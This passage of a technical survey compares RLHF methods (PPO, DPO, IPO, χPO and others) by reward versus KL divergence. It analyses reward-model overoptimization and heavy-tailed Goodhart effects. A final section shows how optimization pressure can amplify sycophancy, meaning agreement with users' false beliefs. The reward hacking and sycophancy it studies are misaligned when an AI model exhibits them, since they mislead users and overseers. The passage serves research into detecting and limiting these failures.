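PPO looks more efficient than DPO when reward is divided by KL, but DPO looks more efficient when reward is divided by √KL. Neither ratio is enough to rank the methods, because each is a fair measure only if reward rises linearly with its denominator. A fair comparison needs both methods at the same KL. Response length complicates this comparison, since DPO's KL was 1.7 times PPO's per response but 2.1 times PPO's per token.

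Wu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate only for PPO. They tried five values and used the best one for the other methods, which should favor PPO. They doubled PPO's batch size so that every method trained on the same number of responses, but this meant PPO trained on twice as many prompts as the others.

Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.02 to 0.2 also shifted P3O's own frontier, slightly increasing the reward at a given KL but lowering the final reward. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar gain with PPO, but it disappeared when they measured the gold reward. A small lead on a proxy frontier may therefore bring no real improvement. Wu and colleagues did also use GPT-4 to compare the dialogue responses, and it preferred P3O to PPO 57.0% of the time. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O by proxy reward but only 45.4% by GPT-4's judgement, which is consistent with some overoptimization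 at DPO's higher KL.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

Comparisons of DPO with PPO change the loss, the source of the responses and the reward model at once. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the IPO loss for both its online and offline runs and changes only the source of the response pairs.

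The four datasets covered Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model served as the gold judge, learning the original human preferences and then relabeling all the pairs. Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. For online IPO, a proxy model of the same size as the policy first learned from the labels and then judged the policy's new responses. Both methods therefore used the same preference data, but the offline runs had more accurate labels.

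The vertical axis showed the win rate over 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model. KL was measured on 256 prompts by computing the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each token. All of these prompts came from the training data.

Win rates for both methods rose and then fell as KL increased. Online IPO generally had a higher win rate at equal KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. These results support the claims that online training reaches a higher peak and needs less KL for the same quality, but Tang and colleagues did not measure whether its quality declines more slowly after the peak.

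The search over settings was lopsided. The online runs used a single configuration: 4,000 updates, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. For offline IPO, the researchers pooled results from three learning rates, three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and two training lengths (4,000 and 20,000 updates), up to 18 combinations. IPO as they describe it pulls the log-ratio gap toward 1/(2β), so these values of β correspond to targets of 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. (One formula in the paper gives the target as β/2, which contradicts its description of β and its appendix.)

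Pooling helps the offline method if one compares the online curve with the best offline points, because noise inflates the top result, as it does when choosing the best checkpoint. The inflation is about 2 percentage points for 18 equally good settings with independent errors and win rates near 50%. This comparison is fairer than using the average offline point, which would penalize offline IPO for its bad settings. Online IPO still had the higher peaks despite the offline method's advantage.

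The single online configuration, however, came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization task, where the gap was among the largest. Tang and colleagues did not retune it for the other datasets, so online IPO might do better on those datasets than their plots show.

The methods also used different amounts of compute, by design. Online IPO trains an extra model and samples two responses per prompt throughout training, which comes to 256,000 new responses over 4,000 updates of 32 prompts each. The plots therefore do not show which method gives better results for the same compute.

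### Why online training did better

Online training might perform better because it sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training offline on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, although losing only one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the advantage, even though the data were the same, but performance dropped only when the order became quite random. On the Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled pairs came much closer to matching online training.

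Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap in IPO. The pairs seem to help most when they resemble what the policy is currently writing.

Better responses did not help either. The researchers built a dataset from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label the pairs. Offline IPO trained on these pairs for 20,000 updates and barely improved on the supervised model. They then varied the source of each response:

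| Source of the two responses | Result of offline IPO |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the supervised model's own output | Among the best |
| Supervised model and online policy after 800 updates | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 updates, both responses | Barely above the supervised model |

Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the model that training started with. This may be because, when the policy almost never generates either response, training can change which one is more likely without changing what the policy usually generates.

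The failure of the high-quality dataset conflicts less with IPO's theory than Tang and colleagues suggest. They see a conflict because the theory describes the optimal policy as an improvement on whatever policy generated the data. But the optimal policy maximizes its win rate against that policy minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, so a strong penalty can make it worse than the policy that generated the data. The theory still does not predict that training will barely help. Tang and colleagues' explanation, that the theory assumes data covering every possible response, seems plausible.

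The proxy model judges pairs better than offline policies do, which is a third possible explanation. Its training accuracy was about 70–90%, while offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But among offline runs, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate, and online policies wrote better responses despite classifying the original pairs slightly worse than chance. Every method also made the dataset's chosen responses less likely, offline IPO most of all. As described earlier for DPO, offline training can reduce its loss while making both responses in a pair less likely.

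The researchers next replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response of each pair. Online training kept its advantage on two of the three datasets shown, but on the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so coverage explains the gap much better than it does for IPO.

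Increasing policy size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly and did not close it, though offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of three datasets. The larger models also used smaller batches and fewer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Access to the judge

Online training needs a scorer for fresh responses, and the scorer's quality can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. For the offline data, they sampled several responses from the supervised model for each of 120,000 prompts, then labeled the response that the judge scored highest as chosen and a random response as rejected.

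The online method shown here, RPO-bwd, samples four responses per prompt and trains the policy's implicit rewards to match the scores of an explicit reward model. In some runs that model was the gold judge, and in others it was a reward model trained on the preference pairs. The win rates are against the supervised model on test prompts:

| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
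| Offline RPO-bwd | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO-bwd with the gold judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO-bwd with a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training did better than offline training when it could query the judge, but much worse when it had only the preference pairs. In the second case it trained against a reward model learned from those pairs, and the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Many studies of online methods label their data with an existing reward model and then train against that same model, which gives the online method information that a fixed set of pairs lacks.

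In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, online IPO outperformed offline training even though it had only a learned proxy. The two studies' results may differ because Tang and colleagues used a proxy that evaluated both responses together instead of scoring each alone. The offline data also differed. Sun and colleagues sampled theirs from the supervised model, which is the kind of data that Tang and colleagues found most useful for offline training. Sun and colleagues also compared each method at its best settings, not at equal KL, so their table cannot establish which method uses KL more efficiently.

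Their results suggest that the freshness of data is a matter of degree. When they trained for several rounds, generating new offline data from the latest policy each time, both methods kept improving and the gap between them shrank.

### Reweighting offline data

If offline pairs lose their value as the policy moves away from them, one remedy is to reweight them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

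$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\ \epsilon\right).$$

These are importance weights, which let pairs from the reference policy stand in for samples from the current one, with a cap ε to limit the noise. (The paper prints "max" in this formula, but describes a cap.)

In practice the weights mostly slow learning. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and that of the rejected one by 4. The gap h is then 2. With β = 0.01, the factor σ(−βh) in the DPO gradient is still 0.495, close to its starting value of 0.5, so ordinary DPO keeps training on this pair. The importance weight is $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, so the reweighted method has almost stopped learning from it.

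Nguyen and colleagues tested the method, IS-DPO, on Reddit summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for two passes through the data, with three random seeds. They used a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to score the trained model's summaries against the chosen ones. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of its regularized variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL grew. IS-DPO levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats (√KL ≈ 5.5) and did not decline.

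The IS-DPO paper presents two results as evidence of more efficient use of KL, but they support different claims. One shows that IS-DPO stops before performance begins to degrade. The other, at β = 0.1, shows that IS-DPO reached a higher win rate than the other methods while using more KL. This establishes efficiency only if the other methods would have done worse at that same KL. Because IS-DPO limits training much like early stopping does, the most informative comparison would be with ordinary DPO stopped at its own peak. The study also had no online runs, so it does not show how much of the advantage of online training reweighting recovers.

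### Equal frontiers, different verdicts

Two methods can have the same frontier and still get different verdicts from a judge. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* introduces KLQ, an online method that learns the value of each possible next token. It writes this value as

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s),$$

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and V is a learned estimate of how well the response will turn out. Training fits Q to the rewards that follow, minus the KL penalty. Because the policy appears inside Q, a better estimate of Q automatically changes the policy. The researchers prove that an idealized version of these updates matches a variant of PPO with an added penalty on movement from the previous policy.

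A comparison of KLQ and PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models and 75,000 sampled responses per run. It varied β and plotted the final proxy reward against the final KL on held-out prompts. The two methods had nearly the same reward-KL frontier on both datasets. The curves were noisy even after smoothing, and there were few repeated runs, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Compute per update was equal, but the default settings came from earlier tuning of PPO, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage.

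When GPT-4o mini compared the responses, it preferred KLQ at every β on both datasets. This could mean that KLQ's responses are better in ways that the proxy reward misses. But the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, with the responses to each shown in both orders, so the standard error is up to 9 percentage points. Every β used the same prompts, so the repeated wins are not independent evidence. The methods were also compared at equal β, and they may have ended at different KL.

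The choice of judge can change which method wins. *Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.25 with PPO summaries from greedy decoding. GPT-4 preferred DPO 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. People preferred DPO 58% of the time. The researchers note that GPT-4 with the simpler prompt favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In the dialogue experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a version of DPO that penalizes length had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO when the reward model was the judge (83.9% against 81.8%), but a lower one when GPT-4 was (58.0% against 71.1%).

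DPO's lead over PPO depended on the sampling temperature used in evaluation. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), DPO beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, which was PPO's best result at any temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the base model's level, while DPO's fell much less, so testing only at temperature 1 would have shown a far larger gap.

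Average rewards and win rates can also rank the same policies differently. Suppose the opponent's responses always have a gold reward of 0. Policy A always scores 0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 62% of comparisons. Policy B scores 4 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. Its average reward is 1, twice that of A, but it wins only 55% of comparisons. A policy that has begun to exploit its reward model on some prompts and not others could have gold rewards distributed like B's. At the same KL, it would then rank above A on a plot of average reward and below A on a plot of win rate.

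## Why equal KL is not equal pressure, and other yardsticks

KL divergence counts every change in a policy's responses, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model ends half of its emails with "Best wishes" and half with "Kind regards", and training makes it always write "Best wishes". If the reward model scores both sign-offs equally, the policy has moved log 2 = 0.69 nats from the reference policy with no change in reward. Best-of-4 sampling moves it only 0.64 nats, yet the reward model scores the result above a fresh response from the reference policy 80% of the time.

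### Movement unrelated to the reward

The KL of independent changes adds up, so ten habits like the sign-off would put a policy 6.9 nats from the reference, as far as best-of-2,800. A policy that combined best-of-4 with the fixed sign-off would be 1.33 nats from the reference. Best-of-9 has almost the same KL, 1.31 nats, but it wins 90% of comparisons by proxy score, while the combined policy wins 80%.

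The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two kinds of movement. For each prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\text{scores under } \pi \,\|\, \text{scores under } \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{average KL among responses with equal scores}.$$

The sign-off contributes 0.69 nats to the second term and nothing to the first. With best-of-4, all 0.64 nats are in the first term. The second term can also include harmful changes, such as new factual errors that the reward model fails to penalize.

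An important change can also produce only a small KL. If a policy gives dangerous advice in 1% of its responses instead of 0.01%, the KL is 0.036 nats, less than a fifth of the KL of best-of-2.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a policy can have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL while its true reward stays the same. They define the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The result applies when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

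Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Responses above the threshold score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises. In the example below, the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10. The last column assumes that the true reward is normally distributed, so a given KL can change its average by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations.

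| Threshold t | Responses above t, before and after | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million; 10% | 1.06 | About 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion; 1% | 0.15 | About 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵; 0.01% | 0.0024 | About 15 | 0.07 |

If the scores followed a normal distribution with the same variance, this gain would require at least 150 nats of KL. With a heavy tail, the penalized objective has no maximum at any β, because the policy can always gain more reward with less KL. This part of the theory requires the true reward to have a light tail, since otherwise a small KL would not limit the change in true reward either, but it does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

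The outcome is much better if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, the error factor doesn't affect the average true reward, which is the same as a perfect proxy would give at the same β. If the true reward has no upper limit, this average keeps growing as β falls. But some of the KL is still wasted on raising the error, and when both parts are normal with equal variance, that share is half.

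Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results for selection, which they modelled as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. When the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. Replacing the KL penalty with selection therefore does not solve the problem.

These results show which policies exist, but training may not find them. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the paper, a reader objected that a run could learn such a policy only by sampling the extreme responses, whose scores would stand out. The post had said it was impossible to detect these policies from their actions, and the reply changed this to "difficult". The numbers in the table support the reader's objection, since a run that starts at the reference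 policy and samples a million responses would almost certainly not produce one that occurs once in a billion.

Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat, Starling's scores were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, Pythia's scores were also approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of possible text, so worse cases may exist.

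Light tails and independence together would prevent overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that reward model errors depend on the true reward. They give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, but the very highest scores come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. Selecting ever higher scores therefore takes the average true reward to 1 and no further. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but higher scores still favor the better responses within the noisy group.)

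The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how its error is related to the true reward, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) stressed the danger of heavy tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a case where the true reward and the error are normally distributed and correlated. If the true reward has the larger variance, it still grows without limit as the proxy threshold rises. In a second case, the true reward is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mostly on bad responses. The true reward then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the average true reward to a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth when it is 5.

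### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy writes often, so its accuracy may not carry over to a policy that writes different ones. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this risk with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

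where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence. If the reward model's typical error on reference responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most about ε√C. A coefficient of 100 therefore allows errors ten times as large.

KL controls coverage too weakly because it averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which greatly reduces the influence of extreme values. In the second row of the table above, the KL is 0.15 nats but C is about 100,000. A policy that drops the worst 14% of the reference policy's responses also has a KL of 0.15 nats, but its C is 1.16.

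A limit on C also blocks the heavy-tail construction, because the average proxy reward can rise by at most √(C − 1) times its standard deviation under the reference policy. This protection fails if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a training method called χPO. DPO scores a response by β times the log of its probability ratio z. χPO replaces log z with z + log z and clips the difference between the two responses' scores. For a response that has become ten times as likely, the score rises by 11.3β instead of 2.3β, so a much smaller change in probability satisfies the same preference. The new score corresponds to a penalty that adds chi-squared divergence to KL. The KL part is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's derivation fails when that happens.

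For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, compared with roughly 11 under the combined penalty.

The paper illustrates the difference with a problem in which the data are silent about two rare responses. For ten comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 a probability of 50%, a rare good response with reward 1 a probability of 5%, and a rare bad response with reward 0 also 5%. The remaining 40% has reward 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, the fitted reward model may swap them. Optimizing this mistaken model gives the following true rewards:

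| Method | β = 0.1 | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| χPO | 0.36 | 0.37 |

At β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad response 94% of the time and χPO gives it 26% of the time. Most of that gap comes from using the same β for two penalties of different strength. When each method uses its best β, χPO's advantage is small here, but Huang and colleagues show that it grows with dataset size.

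Their main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy. The shortfall in true reward shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage coefficient of the other policy. The theorem assumes that:

- the reference policy generated both responses in every pair
- judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a bounded true reward
- the language model can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty
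- the implicit rewards stay within a known range

The best rate also requires a β that depends on the unknown C, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The paper proves that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In an experiment on Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with each method, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline:

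| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated long training and a small β much better, but the best results of the two methods differ by less than their standard errors. χPO also had a much lower KL at the same β. The experiment therefore supports χPO as a safer default, without establishing that it gives better summaries than DPO at equal KL.

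Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for online training from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. For a language model that treats each response as a single action, one such bound is

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big[\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}\Big],$$

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. It follows from writing the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error, whose average can rise by at most √(C − 1) standard deviations. For best-of-n, C equals n²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores are normal, the bound guarantees an improvement only above these correlations:

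| n | KL (nats) | C | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

These requirements cover the worst possible error, so best-of-1,000 can easily help even with a proxy that doesn't meet them. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive to their coefficient than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward. A later theoretical paper, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), analyzes a family of penalties that includes KL in both directions and total variation distance.

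### Are nats from reinforcement learning more dangerous?

Researchers debated this question in the comments on a forum post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022). One commenter, davidad, pointed out that people approve of answers that sound well reasoned, and that in ordinary text such answers are more likely to be right. He argued that reinforcement learning can break this correlation by strengthening whatever produces approval, whereas filtering finished responses preserves it.

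Erik Jenner argued that 30 nats of reinforcement learning could give worse results than best-of-n with $n = e^{30}$, or about 10¹³ samples. In his example, a measured and an unmeasured quantity are normally distributed and positively correlated. Picking the sample with the highest measured value also tends to give a high unmeasured value, but training could shift the measured quantity alone.

Suppose the measured and unmeasured values have a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1. Best-of-1,000 raises the measured value by 3.24 and the unmeasured one by 1.62. Shifting only the measured value by 3.24 gives a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, while shifting both by the same amounts as best-of-1,000 gives 5.25. A KL penalty therefore favors raising both values together, by a margin of 1.75 nats. This supports Buck's reply that training with a KL penalty only reweights the original distribution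 toward approved answers, and that which method does more harm depends on how the proxy and the true reward are jointly distributed.

Real training may not reach that ideal reweighting. Sam Marks described a model that mixes three components: one produces text that is both true and persuasive, one produces true text, and one produces persuasive text. If training for persuasiveness can adjust only the mixture, it may put all the weight on the third component and lose truthfulness, while filtering would increase both truthfulness and persuasiveness. Paul Christiano answered that this happens only because the model cannot represent the better distribution. Marks doubted that the example explains failures in practice, since overoptimization also occurs with best-of-n.

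LawrenceC gave an example that favors selection for a different reason. It has a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Choosing at random among sentences that score above 99 gives the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. Under a KL penalty, keeping the adversarial sentence's probability below 1% requires a β of about 11,000, which raises the average reward of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.08. The problem depends on the size of the error in the reward, so clipping the reward at 100 would remove it.

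Rohin Shah expected selection to be worse in one respect, because it has to rely on ever more extreme samples, while reinforcement learning can change how the model produces high-scoring answers. LawrenceC noted that best-of-10¹³ is not clearly safe either.

In the 2022 experiments, PPO overoptimized more slowly per nat than best-of-n sampling, so the results do not support the claim that a nat from reinforcement learning does more damage. But PPO can easily reach a KL of 30 nats, and nobody draws the roughly 10¹³ samples per prompt that best-of-n would need to match it. Reinforcement learning is riskier in practice mainly because it can move the policy much further from where it started.

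### Other horizontal axes

A plot of gold reward can use several other quantities in place of KL.

| Axis | What it holds equal | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The average score | Any method whose responses the same reward model can score |
| Win rate by proxy score | The average rank among reference responses | The same methods |
| Chi-squared divergence | A limit on how much the reward model's error can grow | Policies with known probabilities, and best-of-n through a formula |
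| Number of updates | The count of optimizer steps | Training only |
| Compute | The cost | All methods |

Measuring pressure by **proxy reward** ignores harmless changes such as the sign-off, and in 2022 it made PPO and best-of-n look more alike than KL did. It suits methods that maximize the same reward model. DPO has no explicit reward model, so a score assigned afterwards measures something that DPO did not directly maximize. The average score can also mislead, because a gain of 15 may come from a modest improvement in every response or from absurd scores on 1% of them. Once the score nears its maximum, a policy can keep getting worse while its score stays the same.

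**Win rate and quantiles.** Ranking each response by reward among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary scale of the rewards. The average quantile is the win rate against the reference policy. A policy with win rate w does as well by this measure as best-of-n with n = w/(1 − w), so a 95% win rate corresponds to best-of-19. Converting to n makes win rates close to 100% easier to tell apart. But 1,000 reference responses per prompt are too few to measure quantiles much above 99.9%, and a strongly trained policy may outscore all of them.

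Policies with equal win rates can also have different distributions of quantiles. A policy that always wins on half of its prompts and is unchanged on the rest has a win rate of 75%, the same as best-of-3 on every prompt. Reporting the distribution of quantiles would show the difference. Plotting the same checkpoints against both KL and win rate also helps show where methods differ. If one method uses more KL but the two methods' curves coincide when plotted against win rate, the extra KL probably came from changes that did not affect the proxy's ranking.

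**Chi-squared divergence** is the most relevant measure if the main worry is a reward model that fails on unfamiliar responses, but it also counts irrelevant changes. The fixed sign-off gives C = 2, close to the 2.3 of best-of-4, and ten such habits give C = 1,024. It becomes enormous for long responses because independent token-level factors multiply. A factor of 1.1 per token becomes 190 million over 200 tokens. Sample estimates are also unreliable, because one response with a log-ratio of 30 contributes as much as half a billion responses with a log-ratio of 10.

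Comparing runs by number of updates is informative only when the optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule match, and best-of-n has no updates to count. Runs can reach the same KL after different numbers of updates. Lambert writes that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may need more updates to reach that KL. Gao and colleagues found no such reduction in overoptimization.

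**Compute.** Comparing methods at equal compute is useful for budgeting, but the same compute can produce very different amounts of optimization. Doubling the samples in best-of-n from 64 to 128 adds about 0.7 nats of KL, while doubling the length of an unpenalized PPO run can roughly quadruple its KL. With a larger model, the same n takes more compute, but the formula for its KL doesn't change. The comparison also depends on how much the model is used, because best-of-n generates extra samples for every request, while training happens once. Tang and colleagues sampled 256,000 responses in each online IPO run, as many as best-of-64 generates for 4,000 requests. That count leaves out the compute for the training updates.

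## Measuring pressure on a single behaviour

Whole-policy measures such as KL divergence and win rate each summarize all the changes in a model's responses as one number. Researchers can instead measure how much a control changes a single trait. The best-studied example is sycophancy, narrowly defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. For an ideal policy, the change in such a trait follows exactly from the rewards of the reference policy's responses.

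### The covariance formula

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a trait by a score g for each response. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. They use β for the inverse of the usual penalty coefficient, so their β grows with optimization pressure. In terms of the usual β, the optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so the average of g under this policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Since Z is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the original average of g leaves a covariance:

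$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

For a yes-or-no trait, let $m_1$ be the average of the exponential weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with the trait and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Optimization multiplies the odds of the trait by $m_1/m_0$, so the trait becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Suppose the trait is sycophantic agreement with a user's false belief, and the ratio is 2. A model that agreed half of the time before optimization will agree 67% of the time afterward, but one that reliably corrected the belief, agreeing only 1% of the time, will reach just 2%.

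Under weak pressure, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the change in the trait is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)/\beta$. Sycophancy on a prompt then rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if their average reward is lower.

Best-of-n has a similar formula. It weights each response by $n u^{n-1}$, where u is the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. This weight averages 1, so

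$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,u^{n-1}\big).$$

The best-of-n formula describes the actual procedure, as long as no two candidates tie for the highest score, while the KL penalty formula describes an optimum that a training run may not reach.

### Why the direction can reverse

Increasing the pressure can reverse the direction in which a trait changes. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement first rises and then falls. Swapping the roles of agreeing answers and corrections gives the more worrying case, in which agreement first falls and then rises. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief half of the time and corrects it the other half. Its corrections always have a reward of 1. Of its agreeing answers, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, perhaps because they are unusually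 warm and persuasive.

| β | KL (nats) | Agreement, exact | Agreement, weak-pressure approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 48.4% | 48.3% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 46.4% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 51.7% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 84.8% | 15.0% |

Agreeing answers have an average reward of only 0.3, so weak pressure reduces agreement. But as β falls, the exponential weight increasingly favors the highest rewards, and at β = 0.5 the few agreeing answers with a reward of 3 dominate. KL rises throughout, so it does not show this reversal. The approximation is good at β = 10 but has the wrong sign at β = 1 and below.

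A result in the paper's appendix explains the turning point. As 1/β grows, the trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward under the current policy:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r).$$

At the start of training, agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Training removes the low-reward agreeing answers first, and near β = 2 the remaining ones have the same average reward as the corrections. Beyond that point, raising the pressure increases agreement.

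The effect of best-of-n on agreement reverses even more sharply in this example. Best-of-n returns an agreeing answer if at least one candidate has a reward of 3 or if all candidates have a reward of 0, which has probability $1 - 0.95^n + 0.45^n$. Agreement falls from 50% to 23% at n = 4, then climbs to 56% at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64. A developer who tested only small values of n would conclude that selection makes the model less sycophantic.

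### How a biased reward arises

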